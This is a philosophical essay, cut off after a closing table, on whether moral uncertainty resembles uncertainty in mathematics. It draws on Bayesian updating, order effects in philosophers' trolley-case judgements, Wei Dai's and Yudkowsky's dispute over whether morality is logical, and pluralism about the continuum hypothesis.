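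Pólya described the general pattern. If a conjecture implies some consequence, and the consequence turns out to be true, the conjecture becomes more credible. He was describing how much confidence is justified, as Franklin emphasizes, and not only what persuades people. We can work out how much more credible the conjecture becomes using the ordinary rule for updating credences. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in the conjecture. If the consequence had a probability of 0.5 even if the conjecture were false, their credence rises to:

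0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the consequence would have been surprising, with a probability of only 0.1 if the conjecture were false, their credence rises to:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

If the consequence was certain to be true anyway, confirming it changes nothing.

In 1735, Euler used an analogy to find the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, where the denominators are the square numbers. A polynomial can be written as a product with one factor for each value of x that makes it zero. Euler applied the same rule to sin x ÷ x, although it is not a polynomial and infinitely many values of x make it zero. This gave him a sum of π²/6, or about 1.644934. Nobody had shown that the step was legitimate, but he had already calculated the sum by another method and got the same digits. If the analogy were unsound, the chance of matching six decimal places might be one in a million. Someone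 who had given the analogy only a 1% chance of being sound would, after seeing the match, be more than 99.9% confident that it was.

### The Mertens conjecture

Among the whole numbers up to 31 that have no repeated prime factor, twelve have an odd number of prime factors and eight have an even number (including 1, which has none), so the gap is four. The Mertens conjecture was that, for every n above 1, the gap up to n is smaller than the square root of n, which for 31 is about 5.6. Thomas Stieltjes proposed it in a letter in 1885, and Franz Mertens did so in print in 1897.

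The Mertens conjecture passed every check, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false. Their proof didn't identify a number for which the conjecture fails, and nobody has found one since, even though computers have checked every number up to 10¹⁶. So a claim can be false even when every case anyone has examined supports it.

However, the heuristic evidence was against Mertens's conjecture. Suppose that whether a number has an odd or even number of prime factors is like a coin toss. In n tosses of a fair coin, the gap between heads and tails is bigger than the square root of n about a third of the time. The conjecture implied that the corresponding gap for prime factors is never that big, however far we count. For Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, the same sort of reasoning predicts no exceptions among large numbers. A mathematician who considered both kinds of evidence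 would have had good reason to be more confident of Goldbach's conjecture than of Mertens's.

### Principles as conjectures

A moral principle is like a conjecture because it has implications for an unlimited number of cases, and we can check them against our intuitions. Consider the principle that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. It implies that punching strangers is wrong and buying bed nets is right, and most people agree. Suppose, though, that a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The principle seems to imply that the surgeon should do it, but most people think that would be terribly wrong.

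The ordinary cases provide little support for the principle because almost every rival principle implies the same verdicts on them. In Pólya's terms, these consequences are likely to be true even if the principle is false. Unlike small numbers, which are the hardest cases for Goldbach's conjecture, familiar cases may be the easiest for a moral principle. A principle could therefore do very well in everyday life and still fail in the unusual situations where people most need guidance.

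A principle can also have surprising consequences that people later accept. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by their effect on happiness, argued that the state should not punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. Many people have since agreed with him, most of them for reasons that don't depend on his principle. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.5 in Bentham's principle and think his verdict had only a 0.1 chance of being right if the principle was false. Our credence should then rise to 0.91 by Pólya's pattern.

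But this assumes we know that the verdict is right, when we have only observed that people now judge it to be right. Suppose judgements like theirs are correct 80% of the time. If the principle is true, so is the verdict, and people will accept it with probability 0.8. If the principle is false, they will accept it with probability (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.26. Their acceptance then raises our credence in the principle only to 0.75, or to 0.59 if such judgements are correct 60% of the time. We would also have to count the surprising consequences that people still reject, such as the one about the surgeon.

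Ingrid might instead look for several arguments that reach the same conclusion. She might conclude that eating octopus is wrong because of what the animal loses, because people couldn't justify a rule that allowed it, and because a kind person wouldn't do it. Three arguments are stronger evidence than one if they could go wrong independently. But all three might depend on the assumption that an octopus's death is a serious loss, and people often look for arguments to support what they already believe. In the Miller–Rabin test, the random picks make the rounds independent and a theorem limits how often each round can mislead us, but nobody has a comparable theorem about moral arguments.

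### Reflective equilibrium

A single exception would refute Goldbach's conjecture, but when a moral principle conflicts with an intuition, the intuition may be wrong. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how to handle similar conflicts between rules of inference and particular inferences. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied this approach to justice in 1971 and used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which our principles fit our considered judgements about cases.

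Mathematicians sometimes choose axioms in a similar way. As Baker explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell thought that 2 + 2 = 4 is more evident than any of the axioms from which logicians derive it. Deriving it makes us more confident in the axioms, rather than in 2 + 2 = 4.

Nobody would give up 2 + 2 = 4 to save an axiom, but people have given up strong moral convictions, such as the conviction that people of different races should not marry, to save a principle. Since moral principles and judgements can both change, two people who start with different opinions could reach different equilibria, and one person might reach different equilibria by considering the same cases in a different order.

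The value of reaching equilibrium also depends on what moral claims are about. If Yudkowsky is right, the equilibrium Ingrid would reach after hearing every argument is close to being the answer. For a non-naturalist realist, it is only evidence about the answer, because a set of moral opinions can fit together perfectly and still be false.

### A hundred unreliable calculators

Yudkowsky asks how we can learn the answer to a problem like 19 × 103 if we can only observe physical objects that might be faulty. He imagines a hundred calculators, each with a 10% chance of error. He couldn't treat any one of them as the standard, but together they would give him extremely strong evidence of the answer. If people's moral judgements are attempts at the same computation, their agreement could be evidence in the same way.

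Suppose ten people judge whether eating octopus is wrong. Each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and before we hear from them we think either answer equally likely. Each vote for "wrong" then multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and each vote for "permissible" divides them by 9. If eight vote "wrong" and two vote "permissible", the net effect is six votes for "wrong", and the odds are 9⁶ to 1, or 531,441 to 1. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5, and the same vote gives odds of about 11 to 1.

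The odds are much lower if the judges are not independent:

| | Each source is right 90% of the time | Each source is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judges, split 8 to 2 | 531,441 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |
| Ten independent judges, unanimous | about 3.5 billion to 1 | about 58 to 1 |
| Ten judges who all copied one source | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

If ten people copied their opinion from one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single judge's opinion. If eight of them copied one teacher and two copied another, equally reliable teacher, the vote counts as 1 to 1 and supports neither side.

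Most people's moral opinions are only partly independent of one another, and even a small chance of a shared error limits how strong the evidence from their agreement can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some common bias makes everyone think eating octopus is wrong, whether or not it is. Then even if a million people agree that it's wrong, their agreement can't raise the odds that they're right by more than a factor of 20, because there was at least a 5% chance that they would all agree even if eating octopus were permissible.

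Disagreement is also evidence about how reliable moral judgments are. Ten independent judges who were each right 90% of the time would split evenly on only about one question in 670, while judges who were right 60% of the time would split evenly on about one in five. So if thoughtful people often divide evenly over moral questions, they are probably not both independent and highly reliable.

### Counting the moral pebbles

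The reader who objected that nobody can check a moral judgement by counting pebbles was worried about this kind of shared error. For example, every calculator might wrongly add ten to each result.

We could sometimes discover a shared fault without any pebbles. A calculator that added ten to every result would show 11 for 1 × 1, and we would know something was wrong. Similarly, people who believed that everyone has a right to liberty and also kept slaves could have noticed the conflict. But this works only if the error conflicts with something else we believe. A shared error that affected all our moral opinions consistently would be much harder to find.

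Evolutionary debunking arguments give us a reason to suspect such an error. Natural selection favoured people whose attitudes helped them leave descendants, for example by making them care more about their own children than about strangers. These attitudes would have spread whether or not they were correct. If everyone inherited them, billions of people might agree that parents should put their own children first because they all share the same error.

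We could make a similar argument about arithmetic, since evolution also shaped our ability to count. But if three lions go into a cave and two come out, believing that one lion is still inside helps you survive because one is, so the truth of the belief helps explain why it is useful. By contrast, debunkers argue that we can explain why it was useful to care about one's children without supposing that it is right.

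Some realists reply that survival is generally good, so attitudes that evolved because they promote survival will often be correct. The debunker can object that evolution would make us think survival is good whether or not it is. But it seems hard to assess whether evolution led us towards or away from the moral truth without making some moral assumptions. An astronomer checking a telescope's accuracy also has to rely on some beliefs about the stars, but can get those from other instruments.

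Yudkowsky's account allows a different reply, which is that if evolution helped produce the computation that settles what is right, it had no independent target to miss. The philosopher Sharon Street, who published an influential debunking argument in 2006, considered a related view on which our attitudes determine which natural property "good" refers to. She objected that if other creatures had different attitudes and used "good" for a different property, neither they nor we would be making a mistake. She therefore did not count the view as genuinely realist.

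Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, replies that the same is true of people who use "water" for different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth, yet whether water is H₂O is not a matter of opinion. He accepts that "good" might turn out to refer to something of only local interest. If so, we and the other creatures would not disagree about what is good, and people with the usual intuition about Moral Twin Earth will find that hard to accept.

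Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't protect every intuition. Evolution might have given Ingrid both a moral computation and a disgust response that distorts her judgements about the computation's output. She would then have reason to distrust her judgements about slimy animals in particular. Williamson thinks people can correct some of their biases through reflection, much as physicists moved beyond the limited view of the world that humans began with. He leaves open how far this can go in ethics, but says that evolutionary considerations alone don't set a limit.

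### How reliable is an intuition?

The figures of 90% and 60% were assumptions. To measure the reliability of Ingrid's moral intuitions, we would need moral questions that we could answer without using intuitions like hers. We would have to record her answers before she learned the correct ones. The questions would also need to be similar to the ones we want her help with, because someone who is reliable in judging promises might not be reliable in judging how to treat octopuses. To combine her answers with other people's, we would need to know how often she and they make the same mistakes.

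We could test mathematicians' intuitions by asking them which open conjectures they believe, waiting for proofs and disproofs, and counting how often they were right. But nobody has a list of computation A's answers, so we have to compare Ingrid's intuitions with other moral judgements. This is also true when we use history. If we trust the kind of thinking that led some people to oppose slavery before most others did, we are relying on our own moral judgement that they were right, so we would not detect a bias that we share with them.

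Measuring how often people agree would not be enough either. Two independent judges who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time, but so will two who are each wrong 90% of the time. We can take agreement as a sign of reliability only if we assume that the judges do better than chance and that their errors are independent, and a debunker will deny both assumptions.

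It is easier to show that intuitions are unreliable. Suppose Ingrid judges a hundred cases, each described in two ways, and gives opposite verdicts on the two descriptions in thirty of them. If each case has a right answer, one of her two verdicts is wrong in each of those thirty cases, so at least 30 of her 200 verdicts, or 15%, are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because she might have been wrong both times in the cases where she was consistent.

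## Where moral argument stops resembling proof

Ingrid might find an argument about octopuses convincing at thirty and lose confidence in it at forty after hearing an objection, whereas nobody has had to retract the proof that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Wei Dai used this contrast in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) to reply to Yudkowsky's claim that what is right is a logical matter. He thought moral reasoning is not much like reasoning in logic, and that calling morality logical would lead people to expect too much of it.

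### Arguments that people can turn round

Wei Dai's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every system of logic has a concept of proof, and a method for checking with high confidence whether an argument is a proof.
2. If the system is consistent, nobody can prove both a claim and its denial. Once we have checked a proof, we can accept the conclusion without worrying that someone will prove the opposite.
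3. We have no such method for moral arguments, and people constantly reverse them or cast doubt on them with other moral arguments.
4. So moral reasoning plausibly lacks the good properties of a logical system. The same person might even reach entirely different conclusions by considering the arguments in another order or another mood.

He wrote that, for all we know, someone who reasons about fairness is taking a random walk, in which chance decides each step from one conclusion to the next. One commenter thought the walk was at least weighted. Another asked whether all our beliefs are random walks, with rationality just adding weight in the right direction. But that requires some way of telling which direction is right.

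In two of the essays Wei Dai gave as examples, Yudkowsky urged people who care about one life to multiply, and so to care far more about a million lives, and Wei Dai pointed out that one could divide instead. Suppose Ingrid would pay £5 to save one octopus she sees in a tank, but only £50 to save a million octopuses she will never see. If her concern should be proportional to the number of animals, she could multiply and conclude that the million are worth £5 million to her. Or she could start from the £50 and conclude that each octopus, including the one in the tank, is worth a two-hundredth of a penny. She can't consistently keep both prices and the principle of proportionality, but logic alone doesn't determine which of the three to give up.

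A commenter objected that moral arguments can be valid. If every lie is wrong, and this would be a lie, then this is wrong, regardless of anyone's mood. Another replied that people will reject the premise if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, such as that it is wrong to lie to a terrorist about nuclear launch codes. Both are right. Ingrid can reason validly from premises to conclusions in ethics, as she can in arithmetic, but much of her uncertainty is about the premises.

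Wei Dai's second premise depends on its "if" clause being true. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Frege's foundation for arithmetic, which meant that every claim in the system could be both proved and disproved. Logicians could at least agree that he had found a contradiction, and they repaired the system by changing its axioms.

### The Pythagoreans

In the discussion under his essay, Wei Dai clarified that he was claiming only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and that doing so may turn out to be impossible, not that it is impossible.

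One commenter compared today's moral philosophers with the Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek community that studied numbers. The Pythagoreans had no exact definition of a number, and the commenter thought their answers quite plausibly depended on their state of mind or on how someone framed a problem. They split into warring camps over whether irrational numbers, which can't be written as fractions of whole numbers, exist. Yet later mathematicians made the subject exact. The commenter argued that flaws in how people reason about a subject are not flaws in the subject itself.

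A short proof settles the Pythagoreans' dispute. Suppose the square root of 2 were a fraction p/q in its lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even, and we can write it as 2r. That gives 4r² = 2q², or q² = 2r², so q is even too. But p and q can't both be even if the fraction is in its lowest terms, so there is no such fraction. A Pythagorean who followed these steps had to give up the belief that fractions could express every length, however much he cared about it. Nobody has found an argument that settles the moral question about octopuses in this way.

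The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers from bad moral reasoning that there is nothing exact to reason about. It gives much less support to the hope that ethics will become exact, since people choose the Pythagoreans as an example because mathematics did become exact. The same commenter contrasted this with theology. He thought theologians had reasoned quite carefully with tidied-up religious concepts, but that those concepts referred to nothing that exists. An error theorist would say that moral concepts have the same problem.

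He asked Wei Dai for a comparable subject that had turned out to be impossible to reason about carefully. Wei Dai didn't know how to prove this about any subject, but suggested the question of which sets really exist, since nobody knows how to reason carefully about it and perhaps nobody can.

Wei Dai also compared ethics with decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Decision theorists have no agreed definition of a correct decision either, but they can reasonably expect the right one to be fairly simple, which guides their search. If human values are complex, as Yudkowsky believes, moral philosophers can't use simplicity as a guide. A commenter replied that complexity also explains the slow progress in moral philosophy. The commenter argued that we should expect mathematicians to have got further, because whole numbers are among the simplest structures people can think about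 and human preferences are among the most complicated. That is a fair explanation of the past, but it also gives Ingrid a reason to expect a long wait.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he did not claim to have given morality an "effective description", meaning one that people could use without relying on their own brains' reactions. People rely on those reactions when, for example, they predict what will frighten others by noticing what frightens them. He said that his moral arguments generally appeal to unstated reasons for action that he hopes other people share, and that he does not derive the arguments from axioms. He did claim that these reasons have an effective description, and that any idealized version of them would have one too.

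Wei Dai asked what this claim added. It might mean only that an algorithm could describe how people think about morality, but that is equally true of literary criticism, which nobody calls logical for that reason. It might instead mean that people's reasons for action are the unknown axioms of a consistent system, but nobody is in a position to say that they are. He also asked what procedure takes in moral arguments and unstated reasons and eventually produces a definite set of values.

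Yudkowsky can accept the weaker reading, because the rest of his account adds what distinguishes ethics from criticism. An algorithm could describe how a critic responds to poems, but few people think that a poem is good because that algorithm would output "good". Yudkowsky does think that moral words refer to the output of a computation people carry. Another commenter gave the example of a note in a closed box. If someone has written a number on the note, the box contains a number even if nobody can find out which. Similarly, the answer to Ingrid's question could be a logical fact even if her way of looking for it is hopeless.

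So Wei Dai's argument is compatible with the claim that moral uncertainty is a kind of logical uncertainty, but it counts against the further assumption that people can reduce this uncertainty the way mathematicians do.

### Logic without proofs

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, sided mostly with Yudkowsky. He thought Wei Dai's idea of logic was too narrow, because logicians also study inductive and probabilistic arguments, where it makes no sense to ask for a mathematical proof. He also gave little weight to the fact that people dispute each other's moral arguments, since people also deny evolution and climate change, and that is no reason to doubt either. He placed ethics closer to mathematics than to literary criticism, as a kind of applied logic.

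Pigliucci's comparison with evolution works only if we ignore the experts, because biologists agree about evolution while moral philosophers disagree about morality. Pigliucci accepts this, but says they disagree at a very high level and for technical reasons. Some of their disagreements, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals, are not especially technical.

Pigliucci also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thought Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed one, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. In Pigliucci's view, the axioms of ethics come from the biology of conscious social animals. One of Pigliucci's readers suspected that the two disagreed less than it seemed, since Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why people care about the logical function that favours life and consciousness and not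 the one that favours paperclips.

Another reader pointed out that people's moral judgements change with things as trivial as a smell in the room. Pigliucci replied that they do but ought not to, and that psychology should not be confused with philosophy. This reply assumes that people who reason more carefully are less easily swayed.

### The same cases in a different order

Psychologists have tested that assumption with two well-known cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar, which kills him. Most people object to pushing the man, but many of them think flipping the switch is fine. Philosophers often explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a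 means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.

Until the early 2010s, almost all such experiments used people with no training in philosophy. Some philosophers therefore argued that the results did not apply to experts, as the Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* recounts. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some pairs were like Push and Switch, and others were about harmful acts and omissions, or about careless people who do or don't happen to cause harm. The order affected all three groups' judgements by about the same amount.

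People who saw Push first tended to condemn both pushing the man and flipping the switch. People who saw Switch first usually approved of flipping the switch but still condemned pushing the man. At the end, the experimenters asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Philosophers who had seen Switch first were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse. The shift was larger when the experimenters arranged two pairs of cases to move opinion in the same direction. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine under one arrangement and 28% under the other. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

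The philosopher Regina Rini found this puzzling, because people who have taught the trolley cases for years should be able to remember what they think of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), therefore ran a second experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked participants about their familiarity, their expertise and whether they already had a stable opinion. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about different versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They also added a case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

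People rated flipping the switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 3.2 when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The midpoint is 4, so the order alone moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who rated Push and Switch the same, 2012 | 54% | 73% |
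| All participants who rated Push and Switch the same, 2015 | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who rated Drop and Switch the same, 2015 | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists who rated the two cases the same, 2015 | 26% | 56% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the double effect, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the double effect, 2015 | 59% | 62% |

Participants told to reflect took about twice as long to answer, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Order also affected philosophers who said they were familiar with the cases, had expertise in them, or had a stable opinion about them. The ethics specialists seem to have shifted even more than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could easily be due to chance.

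The wording of a case had a larger effect. In one version of another problem, 800 people are expected to die of a disease, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one in four chance of saving all 800. 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the experimenters described the options by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described the same options by how many would die.

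The last two rows of the table matter most for Wei Dai's argument, and their results conflict. In 2012 the order of the cases seemed to change which principle philosophers accepted, but in 2015 it made no detectable difference. Only 66 philosophers in the 2015 experiment answered under conditions close to those of 2012, too few to show whether the original result was a fluke. The evidence that order changes experts' principles is therefore mixed, though there is good evidence that it changes their verdicts about the cases.

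Later work is slightly more favorable to the experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases, and found that the ethicists showed some of them but had a slight advantage over the laypeople in some cases.

### When the order should matter

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that experiments like these don't show that moral intuitions are untrustworthy. When people judge each case in a series as they see it, they may learn something from the first case that they use in the second. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect, and it need not be a fault. A genuine ordering effect occurs only when people have seen all the same cases and still judge differently because of the order. Horne and Livengood add that memory, perception, testimony and deliberate reasoning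 are all sensitive to order in some way, so if we distrusted every judgement that is sensitive to order, we would have very little left to trust.

This distinction weakens the evidence in the first four rows of the table. Someone who rated Switch first did so before seeing Push, and might have changed the rating afterwards. The question about double effect came after both cases, so it is a better test, but its results are mixed.

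Philosophers are less likely to have learned anything from the experiment. In the 2015 study, 77% of them said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect. Updating also can't explain why philosophers who had seen only one description of the disease problem chose so differently depending on whether that description mentioned deaths or survivors.

Probability theory gives some support to both sides. When someone becomes certain of e and then of f by ordinary conditioning, their credence in h ends up as P(h and e and f) ÷ P(e and f), which is the same in either order. But an intuition rarely makes anyone certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that only changes a person's credence in e:

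new P(h) = P(h given e) × new P(e) + P(h given not-e) × new P(not-e)

Let h be the doctrine of the double effect and e the claim that pushing the man is no worse than flipping the switch. Ingrid's credence in h is 0.1 given that e is true and 0.9 given that e is false. Considering case A leaves her 80% confident of e, and considering case B leaves her 30% confident. If she considers A last, her credence in h is (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.26. If she considers B last, it is (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.66.

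One could say that Ingrid has misused the rule, because the second case should add to what she learned from the first, not erase it. One could also say that she has different evidence in the two orders. Horne and Livengood discuss a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl, and who seems to learn something different from a child who sees the scowl first. It makes sense that order affects what a child learns about her mother's mood, but it is harder to believe that it affects what Ingrid learns from two imaginary cases about boxcars.

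Mathematicians' hunches may well depend on the order in which they consider ideas, too. But they can check a proof afterwards, and the result doesn't depend on which lemma they thought of first. Whether moral reflection that depends on order has a correct result at all is a separate question.

### Minds that reject an argument

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, "No Universally Compelling Arguments", that even a proof doesn't compel every mind that understands it. Minds are physical systems, so for any mind that accepts an argument at a certain moment, we can describe another that does the opposite at that moment. If he is right, moral arguments don't differ from proofs in this respect.

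Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in 1895. Achilles shows a tortoise two premises and the conclusion that follows from them. The tortoise accepts the premises but doesn't accept that if they are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that conditional as a third premise, and he does, but now he doesn't see why the conclusion must be true if all three premises are. Achilles can go on adding premises forever. To reason at all, the tortoise must move from the premises to the conclusion, and a further premise can't make him do it.

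If this counts against morality, it also counts against arithmetic. But the two cases look different if we consider only minds that can function in the world. A mind that didn't want to die, believed that a poison would kill it, and concluded that it should drink the poison would soon die. Almost any goal requires some logic and counting, so we can expect successful minds to share those, but Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer could be very successful without caring about octopuses.

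A proof about what computation A outputs would still convince the machine as well as any other proof, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to do what A recommends.

### The continuum hypothesis

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. This usually causes no trouble, because they agree on a standard list of axioms for sets. But some questions can't be answered from those axioms, and the best known is about the sizes of infinite sets.

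Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. In the 1870s, Georg Cantor proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the points on a line, so there are more points. His conjecture that no set has a size in between is called the continuum hypothesis. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that the standard axioms can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed they can't prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

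Anyone who wants an answer therefore has to argue for new axioms, and these arguments look much more like ethics. Set theorists ask whether an axiom seems natural, whether it has attractive consequences and how well it fits with their other beliefs. They sometimes change their minds, as Hugh Woodin, a leading researcher on the question, did. He argued around 2001 that the continuum hypothesis is false, and later developed a programme on which it would be true. Wei Dai found this kind of reversal in moral argument, so his contrast between ethics and proof doesn't extend to everything mathematicians do.

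But the axioms of arithmetic settle any verdict that A reaches, so Ingrid's question about A is unlike the continuum hypothesis. No proof settles the choice between A and B, just as none settles the choice of axioms.

Some philosophers and mathematicians think there is nothing to settle about the continuum hypothesis. Joel David Hamkins, for example, is a pluralist. He holds that there are many universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. There is a precedent in geometry, where Euclid assumed, in effect, that exactly one parallel to a line can be drawn through a point beside it. People tried to prove this for two thousand years, but we now know of other geometries with many parallels or none. Physicists can ask which geometry describes space, but nobody asks which is correct as pure mathematics. Similarly, pluralists think that a set theorist who knows whether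 the hypothesis is true in each kind of universe has no further fact to look for.

Pluralism has limits even in mathematics. Pluralists usually say that every consistent theory describes some structure, which assumes there is a fact about which theories are consistent. Whether a theory is consistent depends on whether a search for a contradiction would ever find one, which is a question about what a computation does. If pluralists need definite answers to questions like this, they can't also deny that there is a definite answer to what A outputs.

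### What is left to decide

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Justin Clarke-Doane argues that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than our moral ones, since the axioms are open to dispute, and that we have no better empirical reasons to hold them. He thinks someone who rejects moral realism because they can't see how we could know moral facts should reject mathematical realism for the same reason. But he finds one important difference: pluralism can dissolve a mathematical dispute but not a practical one.

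Suppose Ingrid becomes a pluralist about ethics. She thinks that acts can be A-wrong or B-wrong, that both properties are equally real, and that neither has a special claim to be the true morality. She then learns that eating octopus is A-wrong but not B-wrong. In geometry, she would have nothing left to decide, because she can prove theorems in two geometries without choosing between them. But she can't both eat the octopus in front of her and leave it, so she still has to decide which to do.

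Telling her that the English word "wrong" refers to A-wrongness wouldn't help. She could accept this and still ask whether to avoid what is wrong or what is B-wrong. Clarke-Doane thinks the same would happen with any fact she learned, including a moral fact of the kind realists believe in. He concludes that the question of what to do is not a question about facts. The continuum hypothesis may concern real objects, but the dispute over it has no uniquely correct side, and we can dismiss it by saying that both answers are true of something. We can't dismiss practical questions this way, even though no fact answers them.

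Yudkowsky could object that Ingrid can't reason from outside all her computations. When she asks what to do, she is already weighing things like what happens to the octopus and what she would enjoy, and if that process is A, then she is asking A's question. Clarke-Doane can agree that some process in her brain will produce her decision, but learning that her brain runs A tells her what she will probably decide. Yudkowsky himself meant his example of the two calculators to show that predicting a decision isn't the same as making one.

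A realist could instead deny that Ingrid has an alternative to "wrong". Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) examines the idea that any word people use to settle what to do refers to the same property, because that use fixes its reference. If so, "B-wrong" would be either another word for wrongness or a word with no authority over her decision. This would also explain how people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth can disagree. But a realist would still have to explain how using a word to make decisions could attach it to one property rather than another.

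If Clarke-Doane is right, Ingrid could finish all the logical work about A and B and still be undecided. She would then not be ignorant of any theorem or other fact, so it is unclear what a credence of 0.6 would be about.

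## Uncertainty about a moral answer and the absence of an answer

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, uses two cases like these to distinguish uncertainty from indeterminacy. Suppose you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her in an election, and you now think her rival Fred would do a better job. In the case of uncertainty, you have forgotten whether what you said was a promise, and a witness might help. In the case of indeterminacy, you remember every word and exactly how much you had drunk, but your words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly sober enough to bind yourself nor clearly too drunk. You have nothing left to find out, but you still can't say whether you promised.

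Moral indeterminacy is the absence of a fact that settles a moral question, as opposed to ignorance of such a fact. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that Ingrid knows every empirical fact and has unlimited computing power. If she could then answer the octopus question, her earlier uncertainty was ignorance, but if she still couldn't, there may have been no answer.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, used a similar test when someone compared the rules of morality to the rules of chess. If he is unsure about a rule of chess, he can check the international chess federation's website, ask a friend or read a book. Once he knew the results of all these checks, he would have no uncertainty left. If he is unsure whether he cares about the suffering of fish, learning about fish would help, but he thinks some uncertainty would remain even after he had learned everything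 relevant. He says this is partly because he could build several different models of his preferences from the same facts about himself.

Another commenter replied that some naturalist realists, such as Boyd, think ordinary scientific methods can discover what is good, and asked why Steiner was so confident that they can't. A non-naturalist could add that Ingrid might know every fact and theorem and still not know a moral truth. So the test works only if nothing beyond those facts and theorems could settle a moral question. Yudkowsky's account implies this, but many realists deny it.

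### Four ways reflection could go

On Yudkowsky's account, the answer to the octopus question depends on idealized reflection, the imagined process in which Ingrid hears all the facts and arguments and revises her values accordingly. This could go in four ways:

- It settles on one answer, whatever order she hears the arguments in. She doesn't know the answer yet, but it exists.
- It settles on different answers by different routes. This is path dependence.
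- It never settles, because she always meets another argument that changes her mind again.
- Her starting point doesn't specify a procedure. She has plenty of moral reactions, but nothing about her determines which arguments she should hear, which reactions she should discount or when she should stop.

A fully specified computation either halts or runs forever, whether or not anyone can prove which. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searched for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture would ever halt. Likewise, a program that simulated Ingrid hearing a fixed list of arguments in a fixed order would either reach a verdict or not.

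So the indeterminacy comes from an incomplete specification. If different orders lead to different verdicts, each order has a definite verdict, but nothing determines which order counts. If Ingrid would go on changing her mind forever, that is also a definite fact, but nothing determines what it implies about octopuses. She could adopt the rule that an act is permissible unless reflection eventually condemns it for good, and then the question would have an answer. If her starting point specifies no procedure, it is like a program with half its lines missing, and a faster computer wouldn't produce an output.

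*Arguments for moral indefinability* suggests one way a starting point could fail to specify a procedure. It treats ethical theories as procedures that endorse a moral claim, reject it or do neither, and argues that no theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and is also as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. If Ingrid will accept only a procedure that meets all these demands, her standards may rule out every candidate.

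### Two arguments in either order

A toy model shows how path dependence could arise. Suppose only two arguments bear on the octopus question. The loss argument is that killing an octopus deprives it of the rest of its life, which would have been good for it. The planning argument is that death harms only creatures that make plans for the future, and suppose octopuses don't. Anyone who accepts the loss argument comes to see the planning argument as an excuse for eating animals, while anyone who accepts the planning argument comes to see the loss argument as sentimental. Ingrid starts out undecided and accepts whichever argument she hears first.

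| Ingrid's present opinion | Her opinion after the loss argument | Her opinion after the planning argument |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Wrong | Permissible |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

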